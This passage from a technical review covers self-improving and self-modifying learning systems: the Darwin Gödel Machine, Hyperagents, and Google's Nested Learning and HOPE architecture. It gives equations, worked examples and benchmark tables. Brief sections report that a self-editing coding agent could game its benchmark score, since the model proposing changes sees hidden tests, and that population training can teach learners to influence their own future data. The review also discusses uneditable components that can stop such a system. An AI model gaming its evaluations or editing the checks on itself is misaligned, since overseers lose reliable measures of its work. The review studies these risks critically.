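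| sin(t sin(t)) | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

For a straight line, one extra number is enough, and each further one increased the error. On the last function, which oscillates faster and faster, every added number helped. The individuals cannot change the length of their list, the noise or the number of surviving parents.

The result also suggests why population-based training taught learners to give up immediate reward for a later benefit in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A scheme that keeps several survivors can favour a trait that helps only after some rounds, even though each comparison counts only recent results. Selecting for delayed benefits can improve how a learner learns, but it can also teach the learner to influence its own future data.

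### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine was designed to rewrite its own program only after proving that the rewrite would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewriting but replaces the proof with a test. The system is a coding agent, a program that calls a language model to read, write and run code. Because the agent is a program, it can work on its own code, but the language model it calls stays frozen.

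The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one that viewed or overwrote whole files. The system then repeated this cycle 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Give a separate language model the record of a task that the parent failed, and have it propose one general improvement.
3. Let the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more of them if it does well.
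5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the product of two numbers. The first, 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), rises with its score α. The second, 1 / (1 + n), falls with the number n of working children it already has. Suppose the archive holds an agent with a score of 50% and no children, one with 50% and four children, and one with 20% and no children. Their products are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.047, so the system picks them about 77%, 15% and 7% of the time. Even a weak agent keeps some chance, which matters because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

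Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. To see which parts of the system mattered, they also ran versions with something removed. These are the best scores on the subsets of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
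| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always build on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row tests self-reference. When the original agent did all the editing, the scores still rose by 19 and 14 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 and 10. Without the archive, there was almost no progress. The archive and the selection rule, which the agent cannot edit, therefore mattered more than the agent's ability to improve its own editor. But that ability seems real, since 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, against 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

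These figures are less reliable than they look. The best of 80 agents on a few dozen noisy tasks will owe its score partly to luck, and the winner scored 30.7% on all of Polyglot, not 38.0%. The researchers repeated only the full Polyglot run, three times, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas a run with a fixed editor or without the archive cost about $10,000, so the comparison does not show how the cheaper versions would have performed on the same budget.

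Many of the agent's changes were ordinary good engineering. It learned to view and replace parts of a file, to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, and to reject a solution that altered only the test files. Some of these improvements carried over to other settings. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot had a much smaller lead after the same swap, scoring 36.8% on that benchmark against the first agent's 35.6%.

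Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. The score is therefore used to measure both abilities, and the agent might learn to game it. The model that proposes changes is shown the hidden tests for the task that the parent failed. The researchers searched the logs and code by hand for memorised answers and found none, but they warn that optimising for a benchmark alone could introduce weaknesses that the benchmark does not measure.

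This system's changes are easier for an outsider to follow than those of a self-referential matrix, because each change is a readable edit and the archive records which agent made it. The agent cannot alter the language model, the tasks and their scoring, the archive or the formula for choosing parents. The researchers plan to let agents change that formula in future work.

### Making the editor editable

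The assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine fails outside coding, because an agent that gets better at judging images, for example, does not thereby get better at rewriting programs. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by combining two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies existing agents and produces new ones. The meta agent can edit the code of both, including its own procedure for making changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change parts of that procedure, including the human-written instructions for the model that proposes the next improvement.

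Merging the two agents ends the same regress that motivated the move from DeltaNet to a single matrix. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Hyperagents with Gödel Agent, an earlier system that rewrites its own code, and credits both with gains across different kinds of task. Hyperagents keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and population search around the merged program.

Other researchers have mostly kept the agent the same and changed how it is selected. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a modest score can still be a good parent if its offspring do well. The toy model of Lu and colleagues supports this approach, since a better way of improving shows its benefit only in later generations.

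As more of such a system becomes editable, more of the checking has to be done by the parts the agent cannot edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that the agent can never modify and that can evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. For now, their own machine relies on isolated test environments, time limits and people who read the changes.

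## 2025: Nested Learning and the HOPE architecture

Engineers normally choose a model's architecture and its optimiser separately. Ali Behrouz, Meisam Razaviyayn, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni argue in *Nested Learning* that both are learning processes, which differ mainly in what they learn from and how often they change. They presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and published a longer version that December. They also used the framework to design HOPE. One half of HOPE rewrites its own update rule, as a self-referential weight matrix does, and the other learns from an ordinary loss, with different parts changing at different speeds.

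### Sorting components by speed

The framework starts by counting updates. One unit of time is one update step on one data point, and a component's update frequency is the number of times it changes per unit. A component can be anything that holds information, such as a weight matrix, the running averages inside an optimiser, or the memory that a model fills while it reads. Component A is faster than component B if

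- A changes more often, or
- both change equally often, but B's new state depends on A's new state.

Components that update at the same rate belong to the same level. Suppose a linear Transformer reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then takes one training step. Its memory changes 1,000 times and its slow weights change once, so the memory is the faster level.

A nested system is an ordered list of levels. Each level contains one or more learning problems, and each problem has an objective, a stream of data, and a set of allowed parameter values. Gradient descent updates each problem's parameters using that problem's own objective and data.

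Linear attention, the memory inside a linear Transformer, does not look like gradient descent. For each token it adds an outer product:

(9) Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ

The update in equation 9 is one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, on the objective −⟨M k, v⟩. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so the objective falls as the memory's output for the key k lines up better with the value v. Its gradient with respect to M is −v ⊗ k, so the step adds v ⊗ k to M. For the value (3, 5) and the key (1, 0), the gradient has rows (−3, 0) and (−5, 0), and the step adds rows (3, 0) and (5, 0). The slow weights that compute the keys and values have a different objective, the loss on predicting text, and a different data stream, the training texts. A linear Transformer in training therefore has two levels.

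Adding momentum to the optimiser adds another level. Momentum is a running total of past gradients that the optimiser uses in place of the latest gradient alone. In its simplest form, where nothing fades from the total, a training step is

(10) mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + η × gradient, and then wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − mₜ₊₁

where η is the learning rate. Take the network with one weight from the start of this reference, with w = 1 and η = 0.05. The first gradient is −16, so m becomes −0.8 and w rises to 1.8. The second gradient is −9.6, so m becomes −1.28 and w jumps to 3.08, whereas plain gradient descent would have reached 2.28. Here m is a memory too, and its update is a gradient step on the objective −⟨m, gradient⟩. Both m and w change once per example, but the new w depends on the new m, so m is the faster level. Adam keeps one running average of the gradients and another of their squares. Neither depends on the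 other, so they share a level.

Nested Learning treats the architecture and the optimiser as parts of one system, because linear attention's memory compresses a stream of tokens by gradient descent and the momentum term compresses a stream of gradients in the same way. On this view, developers discard a level of the system when they finish training a model and drop the momentum. According to the paper, resuming training without it can affect how well the model learns new skills.

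Nearly every update in machine learning can be described as optimizing an objective, because any rule that adds a change D to a matrix M is a gradient step on −⟨M, D⟩. Such an objective may only restate the update. The one for linear attention has no minimum, because growing the memory's weights can reduce it without limit. Knowing that every level has an objective is therefore not enough to tell whether any level has a goal beyond its update, or what that goal is.

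The ordering by update frequency does show a gap in today's models. A Transformer's attention layers keep every token and solve their learning problem from scratch for each query. The solution is an average of the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Stored values of 2 and 10 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 4. "Nested Learning" treats attention as having an infinite update frequency. The feedforward blocks between the attention layers process each token separately and hold much of what the model learned in training. Their update frequency after training is zero. HOPE adds components that update at frequencies between these extremes.

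### How one level affects another

*Nested Learning* lists several ways for information to pass between levels. They differ in how far they let one level influence another's updates:

| Route | How it works | Example | Influence on the other level's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | One level's output depends on the other's weights or data, but no gradient passes between them | Slow weights compute the query that reads the fast memory | None directly |
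| Backpropagation | Several levels share one backward pass but change at different rates | HOPE's feedforward blocks | Each block changes the error signal that reaches the blocks before it |
| Initialisation | A slower level learns the starting weights of a faster one | The starting matrix W₀ of an SRWM | Determines where the updates begin |
| Generating weights | One network outputs the weights of another | Hypernetworks | Replaces the other network's weights |
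| Generating data | One level produces the stream that another learns from | A network's errors supply the gradients for its optimiser | Determines what the other level learns |

Backpropagation makes the update to one weight depend on the values of others. If a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, the gradient for a contains b as a factor, so doubling b doubles the change to a for the same output error. When blocks update at different speeds, a change to a fast block can therefore affect the size and direction of the next change to a slow one.

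Initialisation has a stronger effect when the weights compute their own updates. In an SRWM, for example, the starting matrix also determines the first update rule.

One component controls another most directly by generating its data. By supplying the other's keys, targets and learning rates, it determines what the other will learn. If the components do this for each other, every update can change how the others update next. The self-modifying half of HOPE works this way.

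### Delta Gradient Descent

HOPE updates its memories with Delta Gradient Descent, a rule the researchers derive by writing ordinary gradient descent as the solution to a small optimisation problem and then changing that problem.

Take a layer with weights W and input x, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient descent gives the W that minimises

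(11) ⟨W x, g⟩ + (1/2η) ‖W − Wₜ‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The first term rewards moving the output against the gradient, and the second penalises moving far from the current weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives g ⊗ x + (W − Wₜ)/η = 0, so W = Wₜ − η g ⊗ x, the usual step.

The researchers object that the first term rewards the same movement whatever the layer already returns for x. They think this suits shuffled training examples, but not a text, where neighbouring tokens depend heavily on one another. They therefore replace the term with a regression. Writing u for −g, the new problem is to minimise

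(12) ½ ‖W x − u‖² + (1/2η) ‖W − Wₜ‖²

For an input of length 1, the solution takes four steps:

1. Set the derivative to zero: (W x − u) ⊗ x + (W − Wₜ)/η = 0.
2. Multiply by η and collect the terms with W: W (I + η x ⊗ x) = Wₜ + η u ⊗ x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.
3. Multiply both sides by the inverse of the bracket, which is I − η′ x ⊗ x, with η′ = η / (1 + η). This is a case of a standard result called the Sherman–Morrison formula.
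4. Simplify the term with u. Its coefficient becomes η − ηη′, which equals η′.

Putting −g back in place of u gives Delta Gradient Descent:

(13) Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ (I − η′ x ⊗ x) − η′ g ⊗ x

The second term is the ordinary gradient step with a smaller learning rate. The first term, which ordinary gradient descent lacks, erases a fraction η′ of the layer's current output for x before the gradient step is applied. It doesn't change the output for inputs orthogonal to x. If the input has length λ instead of 1, the same derivation gives η′ = η / (1 + ηλ²).

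The erasing can make the rule settle on the wrong answer, as an example with a single weight shows. Let the input be 1, the right answer 3, the weight 1 and the loss the squared error, so g = 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With η = 0.25, η′ is 0.2, and the new weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If the same example is repeated, the weight approaches 2, where the output equals u. Ordinary gradient descent would reach the right answer, 3. The rule stops short because equation 12 pulls the layer's output toward its own error signal, and the two can match only while some error remains. The constant erasing may help a memory that has to make room for new material, but the rule is likely to settle away from the minimum when it is used to minimise a fixed loss.

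### Targets that the weights produce themselves

The researchers claim that ordinary backpropagation is already self-referential. Their argument writes gradient descent as a memory that stores a value under a key:

(14) Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + η vₜ ⊗ xₜ, with vₜ = f(xₜ; Wₜ) = −g

The key is the input, and the value is the negative gradient at the output, which depends on the current weights. In the one-weight network with an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, a weight of 1 produces the value 8, so the step adds 0.05 × 8 × 2 = 0.8 to the weight. At the new weight of 1.8, the same input produces the value 4.8. In linear attention, the values come from other weights and do not depend on the memory's current contents.

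This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument for Delta Gradient Descent, which is that gradient descent ignores the state of the weights. The values 8 and 4.8 differ only because the weight has changed. The paper's objection to gradient descent holds if one treats the error signal as given from outside. Delta Gradient Descent then adds a direct dependence on the weights to the indirect one that gradient descent already has.

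From equation 14 the researchers derive a general family of rules, which they call Generalized Gradient Descent. Each step chooses the W that minimises

(15) L̃(W; xₜ, uₜ) + Ret(W; recent weights), with uₜ = f(xₜ; Wₜ)

Here L̃ measures how well the new weights connect the input with the target uₜ, and Ret keeps those weights close to recent ones. The target is self-generated, since a function f computes it using the current weights. Gradient descent and Delta Gradient Descent both belong to the family, with L̃ as in equations 11 and 12.

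The definition places no limit on f, so it counts both backpropagation and SRWMs as self-referential, although only backpropagation pulls the weights towards something an outsider specified. In backpropagation, f contains the right answer and a formula for the error. The weights affect the size of the error but not what counts as one. In an SRWM, f contains no right answer. Finding out what a rule in this family teaches the weights therefore requires examining f.

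### HOPE's self-modifying memory

HOPE builds on *Titans*, which introduced a family of models whose memory is a small network that keeps learning while the model reads. In a Titans memory, slow weights turn each token into a key k, a value v, a query q, a learning rate η and a retention number α. The memory takes a gradient step that moves its output for k closer to v, and α sets how much of its old weights it keeps. Behrouz and Mirrokni explain in *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025) that such a memory prioritizes surprising material. If the memory already returns v for k, the gradient is zero and it learns nothing new.

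As in DeltaNet, the fixed slow weights limit what the memory can store. In a Transformer with a single layer, the key for a token depends only on the token and its position, so the word "bank" at a given position would have the same key in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Adding layers reduces the problem, but the researchers do not want to rely on depth.

They remove the limit in two stages. They first replace the slow weights with memories that also learn from the text, all of them aiming at the same value v. The key for "bank" can then shift as the text goes on. However, all the memories would share one target, and that target would not depend on what each of them already holds. In the final design, each memory therefore computes its own target:

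| Quantity | What produces it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Key k | Key memory, from the token | The address at which every memory writes |
| Value v | Value memory, from the token | The input from which each memory computes its own target |
| Learning rate η | Learning-rate memory, from the token | Sets how strongly every memory writes |
| Retention α | Retention memory, from the token | Sets how much of its old weights every memory keeps |
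| Target v̂ | Each memory separately, from v | What that memory should return for k |
| Query q | Slow weights, from the token | Reads the main memory |
| Output o | Main memory, from q | Goes on to the rest of HOPE |

The main memory, which stores the content, and the four that produce k, v, η and α all change by the same formulas:

(16) v̂ = M(v)

(17) M_new = M (α I − η k ⊗ k) − η × gradient of ‖M(k) − v̂‖²

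In these formulas, M is whichever memory is changing. Equation 17 is Delta Gradient Descent with the retention number added. In practice, each memory is a two-layer network whose input is added to its output.

It is unclear whether a sixth memory produces the query. *Nested Learning* describes the query weights as the only ones that do not adapt, but it also lists q among the memories that equation 17 updates. *VisionHOPE* counts five memories.

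In Titans, the value v is what the memory stores, but in HOPE it works like the query in an SRWM's update. HOPE feeds v into the memory and uses the output as the target. An SRWM does everything with one matrix, whereas HOPE uses separate networks that share the key, learning rate and retention number but have their own targets.

If a memory is a plain matrix, the gradient in equation 17 is (M k − v̂) ⊗ k, because the researchers omit a factor of 2. With α = 1 and a key of length 1, the two parts of the equation together move the memory's output for the key towards half of v̂. The halving comes from using regression twice, once in the rule and once in the objective. It probably matters little here, since training can double the targets. The researchers also give a version with the objective −⟨M k, v̂⟩. Combined with equation 13, it produces the delta rule with forgetting added, although they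 print the rule's last term with the opposite sign.

### One update by hand

In the simplest possible case, each memory is a single number that multiplies its input. Let the token be 1. HOPE scales keys to length 1, so the key is 1 as well. The value, learning rate and retention are then just the numbers held by the memories that produce them, here 3, 0.2 and 0.9. Each memory's target is its own number times 3, and equation 17 becomes

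M × (0.9 − 0.2) − 0.2 × (M − 3M)

| Memory | Before | Its own target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 4 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Value | 3 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Learning rate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Retention | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.99 |

The main memory becomes 4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.4. If the same token arrives again, the value is 3.3, the learning rate 0.22 and the retention 0.99, and the main memory moves from 4.4 to about 5.6. The first update raised the memory by 0.4 and the second by 1.2, because the first changed every quantity used in the second. A real memory has many weights and a nonlinear function, so it may not grow this way.

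### Working in chunks

Updating the memories after every token would force HOPE to process text one token at a time, so it works in chunks. For each chunk, it uses the memories from the end of the previous chunk to compute all the keys, values, learning rates, retention numbers and targets in parallel, then applies the writes. The main memory uses a different chunk size from the other memories.

Within a chunk, the update rule is as fixed as DeltaNet's, and self-reference takes effect only between chunks. If the key memory uses 512-token chunks, nothing it learned from token 3 can influence the key of token 500. A small filter over the latest four tokens supplies some immediate context.

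Behrouz and Mirrokni describe HOPE as having "infinite, looped learning levels". HOPE does contain a loop, because the memory that sets the learning rate also learns at that rate. But Nested Learning defines a level as a group of components with the same update frequency, and HOPE has only a handful of those. "Infinite" can only refer to how changes feed into later changes, as they also do in an SRWM.

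### The continuum memory system

In place of each of a Transformer's frozen feedforward blocks, HOPE has a continuum memory system, or CMS, a chain of such blocks that continue to learn at different speeds. With three blocks, the output for a token is

(18) yₜ = MLP₃(MLP₂(MLP₁(oₜ)))

where oₜ comes from the self-modifying memory and each MLP is one feedforward block. Every block has its own interval C. Its weights θ stay the same until the number of tokens read reaches a multiple of C, and then they change in one go:

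(19) θ_new = θ − the sum, over the last C tokens, of learning rate × gradient

The gradient can be replaced by whatever step another optimiser would take. The researchers obtain the intervals by dividing the longest one by each block's relative frequency. With a longest interval of 2,048 tokens and relative frequencies of 4, 2 and 1, the intervals are 512, 1,024 and 2,048. For a text of 4,096 tokens, this gives the following schedule:

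| Interval | Updates after token | Number of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512, 1,024, 1,536, 2,048, 2,560, 3,072, 3,584, 4,096 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 1,024, 2,048, 3,072, 4,096 | 4 |
| 2,048 | 2,048, 4,096 | 2 |

The three blocks update 14 times in total, compared with 12,288 times if each updated after every token. The model reads the first 512 tokens with its starting weights, and the last updates can affect only later text.

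An independent reproduction on Hugging Face, titled *HOPE*, uses the same schedule, with chunks of 512 tokens and blocks that update after every one, two and four chunks. The model is small, with 30.6 million weights, and according to its page, no official code or weights for HOPE exist. HOPE's designers varied the update interval of the slowest block in their experiments and suggest about 2,000 tokens as a good balance of accuracy and efficiency.

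The researchers expect the different speeds to reduce forgetting. If token 600 contains an important fact, the block with the 512-token interval takes it in at token 1,024. That block then changes six more times before the text ends, so it could easily lose the fact. The slowest block takes it in at token 2,048 and changes only once more, so the fact may survive there. The researchers argue that backpropagation through the blocks' starting weights can then bring it back to the faster blocks.

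The update schedule only partly explains how the slower blocks retain old knowledge. Over 4,096 tokens, all three blocks add up the same number of gradients, but the slowest applies them in two large steps instead of eight smaller ones. Whether it overwrites old knowledge at its next update depends on the size of that step, and each block has its own learning rate. Updating less often delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. The Nested Learning paper states that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general, because a network of limited size has to lose some information to make room for more.

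Unlike the self-modifying memories, the blocks of the CMS reduce the loss of the task itself, which for a language model is the error in predicting the next token. The text supplies that token, so the model needs no human labels. Other tasks may not supply the right answer while the model runs. *VisionHOPE* points out that using a CMS in an image model would mean choosing an extra objective for the blocks to learn from during that time, and adapts only the self-modifying part.

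### Three ways to connect the blocks

The researchers describe three variants of the CMS:

- In the nested variant, each block's starting weights are learned at the next slower level. When the slower level's interval ends, the faster block returns to those starting weights. With the schedule above, the 512-token block would start afresh after every two updates.
- In the sequential variant, the blocks form a chain, and training learns all their starting weights together at the slowest level.
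- In the independent variant, every block receives the same input, and the model combines their outputs, for example as a weighted sum with learned weights.

The choice between the nested and sequential variants affects how long a change can last. In the nested variant, a fast block regularly resets and loses everything it has learned since the last reset, so only the slower levels can carry a change forward. The resets also limit how far the fast block can drift from its trained state. In the sequential variant, which has no regular resets, a fast block can build on its earlier changes for as long as the text continues.

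### Converting an existing Transformer

A developer can add a CMS to a Transformer that has already been trained. The CMS blocks start with the weights of its feedforward blocks, and each is assigned an update interval. The model then updates these weights using equation 19 as it reads. The learning rates control how much the weights can change, and with learning rates of zero the model behaves exactly as before.

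The researchers tested this method on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, which they trained on another 15 billion tokens after the conversion. The conversion leaves the attention layers unchanged. HOPE-Attention is the version of HOPE that uses attention in place of the self-modifying memory.

HOPE-Attention changes its weights while it runs, but its prediction loss, update intervals and form of the update step stay fixed. This makes it closer to dynamic evaluation than to an SRWM, so a good result for HOPE-Attention is evidence about blocks that learn at several speeds, not about the value of self-reference.

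### An optimiser with a longer memory

The researchers also used the CMS to design an optimiser called Multi-scale Momentum Muon, or M3. Ordinary momentum, at a common setting, multiplies the weight on each past gradient by 0.9 at every step, so gradients more than about 43 steps old contribute only around 1% of the total. When a model moves to a new task, the momentum soon retains little information about the directions that mattered for the old one, and the optimiser may change the weights in ways that damage performance on it. M3 keeps a fast momentum term, updated at every step, and a slow one, updated only at fixed intervals with the sum of the gradients since its last update. It evens out the strength of the directions in each term, a technique from an earlier optimiser called Muon, then adds the two with a chosen weight on the slow one. The researchers present M3 as a proof of concept.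 It reached a lower loss than Muon and a version of Adam on an image model, but the extra memory makes it slower than Muon, and they expect difficulties in larger networks.

### What people still decide

HOPE leaves some decisions to the network and others to its designers and the training program:

| Part of HOPE | What it learns from | Where the target comes from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
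| Self-modifying memories | Squared distance between the output for a key and a target | The memory itself | Once per chunk |
| CMS blocks | The loss of the task, such as predicting the next token | The incoming text | Once per interval |
| Starting weights and other slow weights | The same kind of loss, over the training texts | The training texts | During training only |

The designers chose every objective in this table, along with the number of blocks, their intervals and the chunk sizes. They also fixed the form of equation 17, which means that after the erasing and fading in that equation, a memory can write only one outer product per token, under the key that the key memory supplies. Gradient descent then set the starting weights of every memory.

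While HOPE runs, its memories control the keys, targets, learning rates and retention numbers. This also gives them some indirect control over the update schedule. If the learning rate is close to 0 and the retention number is close to 1, equation 17 leaves the memories almost unchanged, which is nearly the same as skipping an update. The memories cannot make an update happen earlier than scheduled.

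## 2025–2026: How well HOPE works and whether its updates stay bounded

In *Nested Learning*, the Google researchers tested the complete HOPE, which combines the self-modifying memory with the CMS, on language modelling and on retrieving facts from long texts. For learning several tasks in sequence, they tested only HOPE-Attention, which lacks the self-modifying memory.

### Learning tasks in sequence

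The researchers converted two Llama 3 models, with about 3 and 8 billion weights, and trained them further. The main baseline was the same model with the same extra training but with frozen feedforward blocks, so it could use new material only by attending to it in the text it had been reading.

In one test, the models sorted short texts into classes that arrived in stages. The three datasets were requests to a digital assistant (150 classes), questions from bank customers (77) and summaries of Wikipedia articles (70). HOPE-Attention had the highest accuracy on all three. It beat a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, a method that adds a separate learner, and the frozen model. The frozen model is the most informative comparison because it differs from HOPE-Attention only in its feedforward blocks.

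In another test, the models learned Kalamang, a Papuan language, and Manchu from reference material in their input, then translated phrases into English. When each language came alone, HOPE-Attention matched or beat the frozen model. When the languages came one after the other, the frozen model fell almost to its level before the test. HOPE-Attention improved with each added level, and with three it nearly matched the frozen model's single-language scores. This is the paper's best evidence that extra levels reduce forgetting, though it covers only two languages.

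The third group of tests asked questions about long documents. One set had 200 questions on 20 fictional patient records of 5,100 to 6,800 words each, and another covered research papers. HOPE-Attention beat the frozen model with any number of levels, and more levels helped. A slowest block that updated every 512 tokens apparently did slightly better than one that updated every 2,000 or so, though it used more compute. This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation that the slowest block helps because it holds on to information longest. They left out Cartridges, a method that sometimes beats the frozen model, because its compute requirements are too different for a simple comparison.

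### Finding facts in long texts

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it. For these tests they trained every model from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The table shows the scores for texts of 16,000 tokens. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model without attention.

| Fact to find | Transformer | HOPE-Attention | RWKV-7 | Titans | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
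| Password | 79.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 12.6 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 5.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One of many similar keys | 61.4 | 60.8 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Answers to several queries | 29.8 | 30.6 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

Behrouz and Mirrokni announced that HOPE manages long-context memory better than the best existing models. These scores support that claim only for models without attention. Among those models, HOPE was best or tied in 16 of the 18 combinations of task and length, and Titans was slightly ahead in the other two, which were among the shortest. The Transformer beat HOPE by a wide margin on most tasks. HOPE-Attention beat the Transformer in 11 of the 18 cases and lost in six, but the two were never more than 3.3 points apart except on the password test, so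 the CMS generally added little to retrieval.

Results were similar on six tests of recalling information from shorter texts. The Transformer averaged 47.2, Titans 38.3 and HOPE 40.4, so HOPE closed about a quarter of the gap between Titans and the Transformer. On five synthetic tasks, such as copying and compression, HOPE matched or beat the Transformer.

HOPE's most striking result came from BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed for a reasoning question through a very long text. GPT-4 and other large models failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Titans and another small model kept up with HOPE to about a million tokens and then dropped quickly, while HOPE maintained its performance at 10 million. But the researchers fine-tuned only the small models on the task, and they note that all of these, including HOPE, can do much worse without fine-tuning. The comparison with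 Titans is fair because both models were fine-tuned, but the one with GPT-4 provides little evidence about the architectures.

### Language modelling and the ablations

For language modelling, the researchers trained models with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on eight tests, most of them common-sense questions:

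| Model | Perplexity, 760M | Accuracy, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 24.18 | 50.1% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| DeltaNet | 24.52 | 49.6% | 18.62 | 51.4% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| HOPE | 18.68 | 52.3% | 14.39 | 58.0% |

HOPE also had better averages than the seven other models in the comparison. Its accuracy lead over Titans was 0.6 points at the smaller size and 1.2 points at the larger, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

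An ablation removes one part of a system at a time to see what that part contributes. The next table gives perplexity averaged over two text collections. The figures are apparently for the larger model, since the one for the full HOPE equals that model's average. The Titans row is the same average, calculated from the language-modelling results.

| Version | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full HOPE | 12.24 | 58.1% |
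| Titans | 13.51 | 56.8% |
| No CMS | 13.04 | 57.3% |
| Gradient descent in place of Delta Gradient Descent | 13.41 | 56.5% |
| No momentum in the memory's updates | 13.58 | 56.9% |
| No retention number | 13.71 | 57.2% |
| Key weights frozen while reading | 13.77 | 56.9% |
| Value weights frozen while reading | 13.90 | 55.1% |
| Query weights frozen while reading | 12.19 | 57.4% |

HOPE's parts depend on one another, so its lead over Titans can't be cleanly divided among them. Without the CMS, HOPE is still ahead by about 0.5 in perplexity and 0.5 points of accuracy. Restoring the CMS widens the lead by another 0.8 on each, more than the other parts contribute without it. But freezing the value weights alone raises perplexity by 1.66 and lowers accuracy by 3 points, which leaves HOPE worse than Titans even with its CMS. The separate losses add up to far more than HOPE's whole lead. The table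 lacks a run that freezes all the self-modifying weights and keeps the CMS, which would have helped. It also gives only one score per version, with no spread between runs.

HOPE's equations leave unclear whether the query weights adapt. The query row shows that they do in the full model tested here, since only weights that normally adapt can be frozen. Adapting them barely improved the results.

Self-modifying networks did much better than DeltaNet at recognising strings that follow a rule, such as having an even number of 1s. HOPE and the SRWM scored 100% on all of these tasks. DeltaNet scored 98.2% on one set of even-or-odd strings, 10.1% on another, and zero on two of the other rules. But an LSTM, which doesn't rewrite its own update rule, also scored 100%. The researchers attribute the high scores to nonlinear recurrence, in which each state depends on the last one in a way that simple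 addition cannot reproduce.

None of these tests measured whether a model still follows instructions or refuses harmful requests after its weights change, and none tracked a model over weeks of use by different people. Only one benchmark reached 10 million tokens, the longest text tested, and the largest model had 8 billion weights.

### Reproductions and a critique

Without official code, outsiders have had to build HOPE from the equations. One version on Hugging Face, *HOPE*, has 30.6 million weights and reads raw bytes instead of words. Its developer trained it on 300 million bytes in about seven hours on one graphics card. On new text, its prediction loss is 1.72 bits per byte, equivalent to choosing among about 3.3 equally likely bytes.

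The model recalled a hidden fact much better than a control did, by 2.59 bits per byte after 1,000 bytes and 2.10 after 6,600. On texts four times as long as those in training, its loss rose from 1.66 to 1.96 bits per byte, though the developer describes the result as flat. The project also includes a test of whether the fast chunked computation gives the same answer as the slow sequential one. The results show that a small HOPE can learn and remember, but they do not test Google's claims that HOPE outperforms other models, because the page gives no scores for a competing model of the same size.

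*Nested Learning Reproduction*, a second unofficial version, aims to match the paper's mechanisms, not its full-scale results. By default, its training does not trace errors back through the memory's own writes, so the outer loop gets no signal about how a write affects later predictions. An experimental mode does trace them. If the program processes several texts at once, they share one fast memory, and what it learns from one can affect how it processes another. The developers therefore use one text at a time for their most faithful runs.

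*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt HOPE's predecessor, Titans, and tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting and recommendation. Titans did not always beat established methods, which the paper attributes to processing the data in chunks. HOPE also works in chunks, so the criticism may apply to it too. However, the same tests found that the Titans memory consistently improved on attention alone. Chunking also lowered accuracy only slightly in *VisionHOPE*, the image model of September 2026. The model was 82.3% accurate with chunks of 14 image patches and 82.4% accurate when it updated after every patch, but it ran 2.86 times as fast with the chunks. Chunks of 28 lowered accuracy to 82.0%.

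The developer of the Hugging Face version also lists stabilizing techniques that Google's paper does not mention, so HOPE's equations may need extra safeguards to run reliably.

### Why the updates can run away

In the one-number version of HOPE, two updates with the same token took the main memory from 4 to about 5.6. If the token keeps arriving, the memory goes on to 10.6, 58 and then about 7,900. Each update multiplies the main memory, the value, the learning rate and the retention number by the same factor, which is

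(20) retention − 2 × learning rate + learning rate × value

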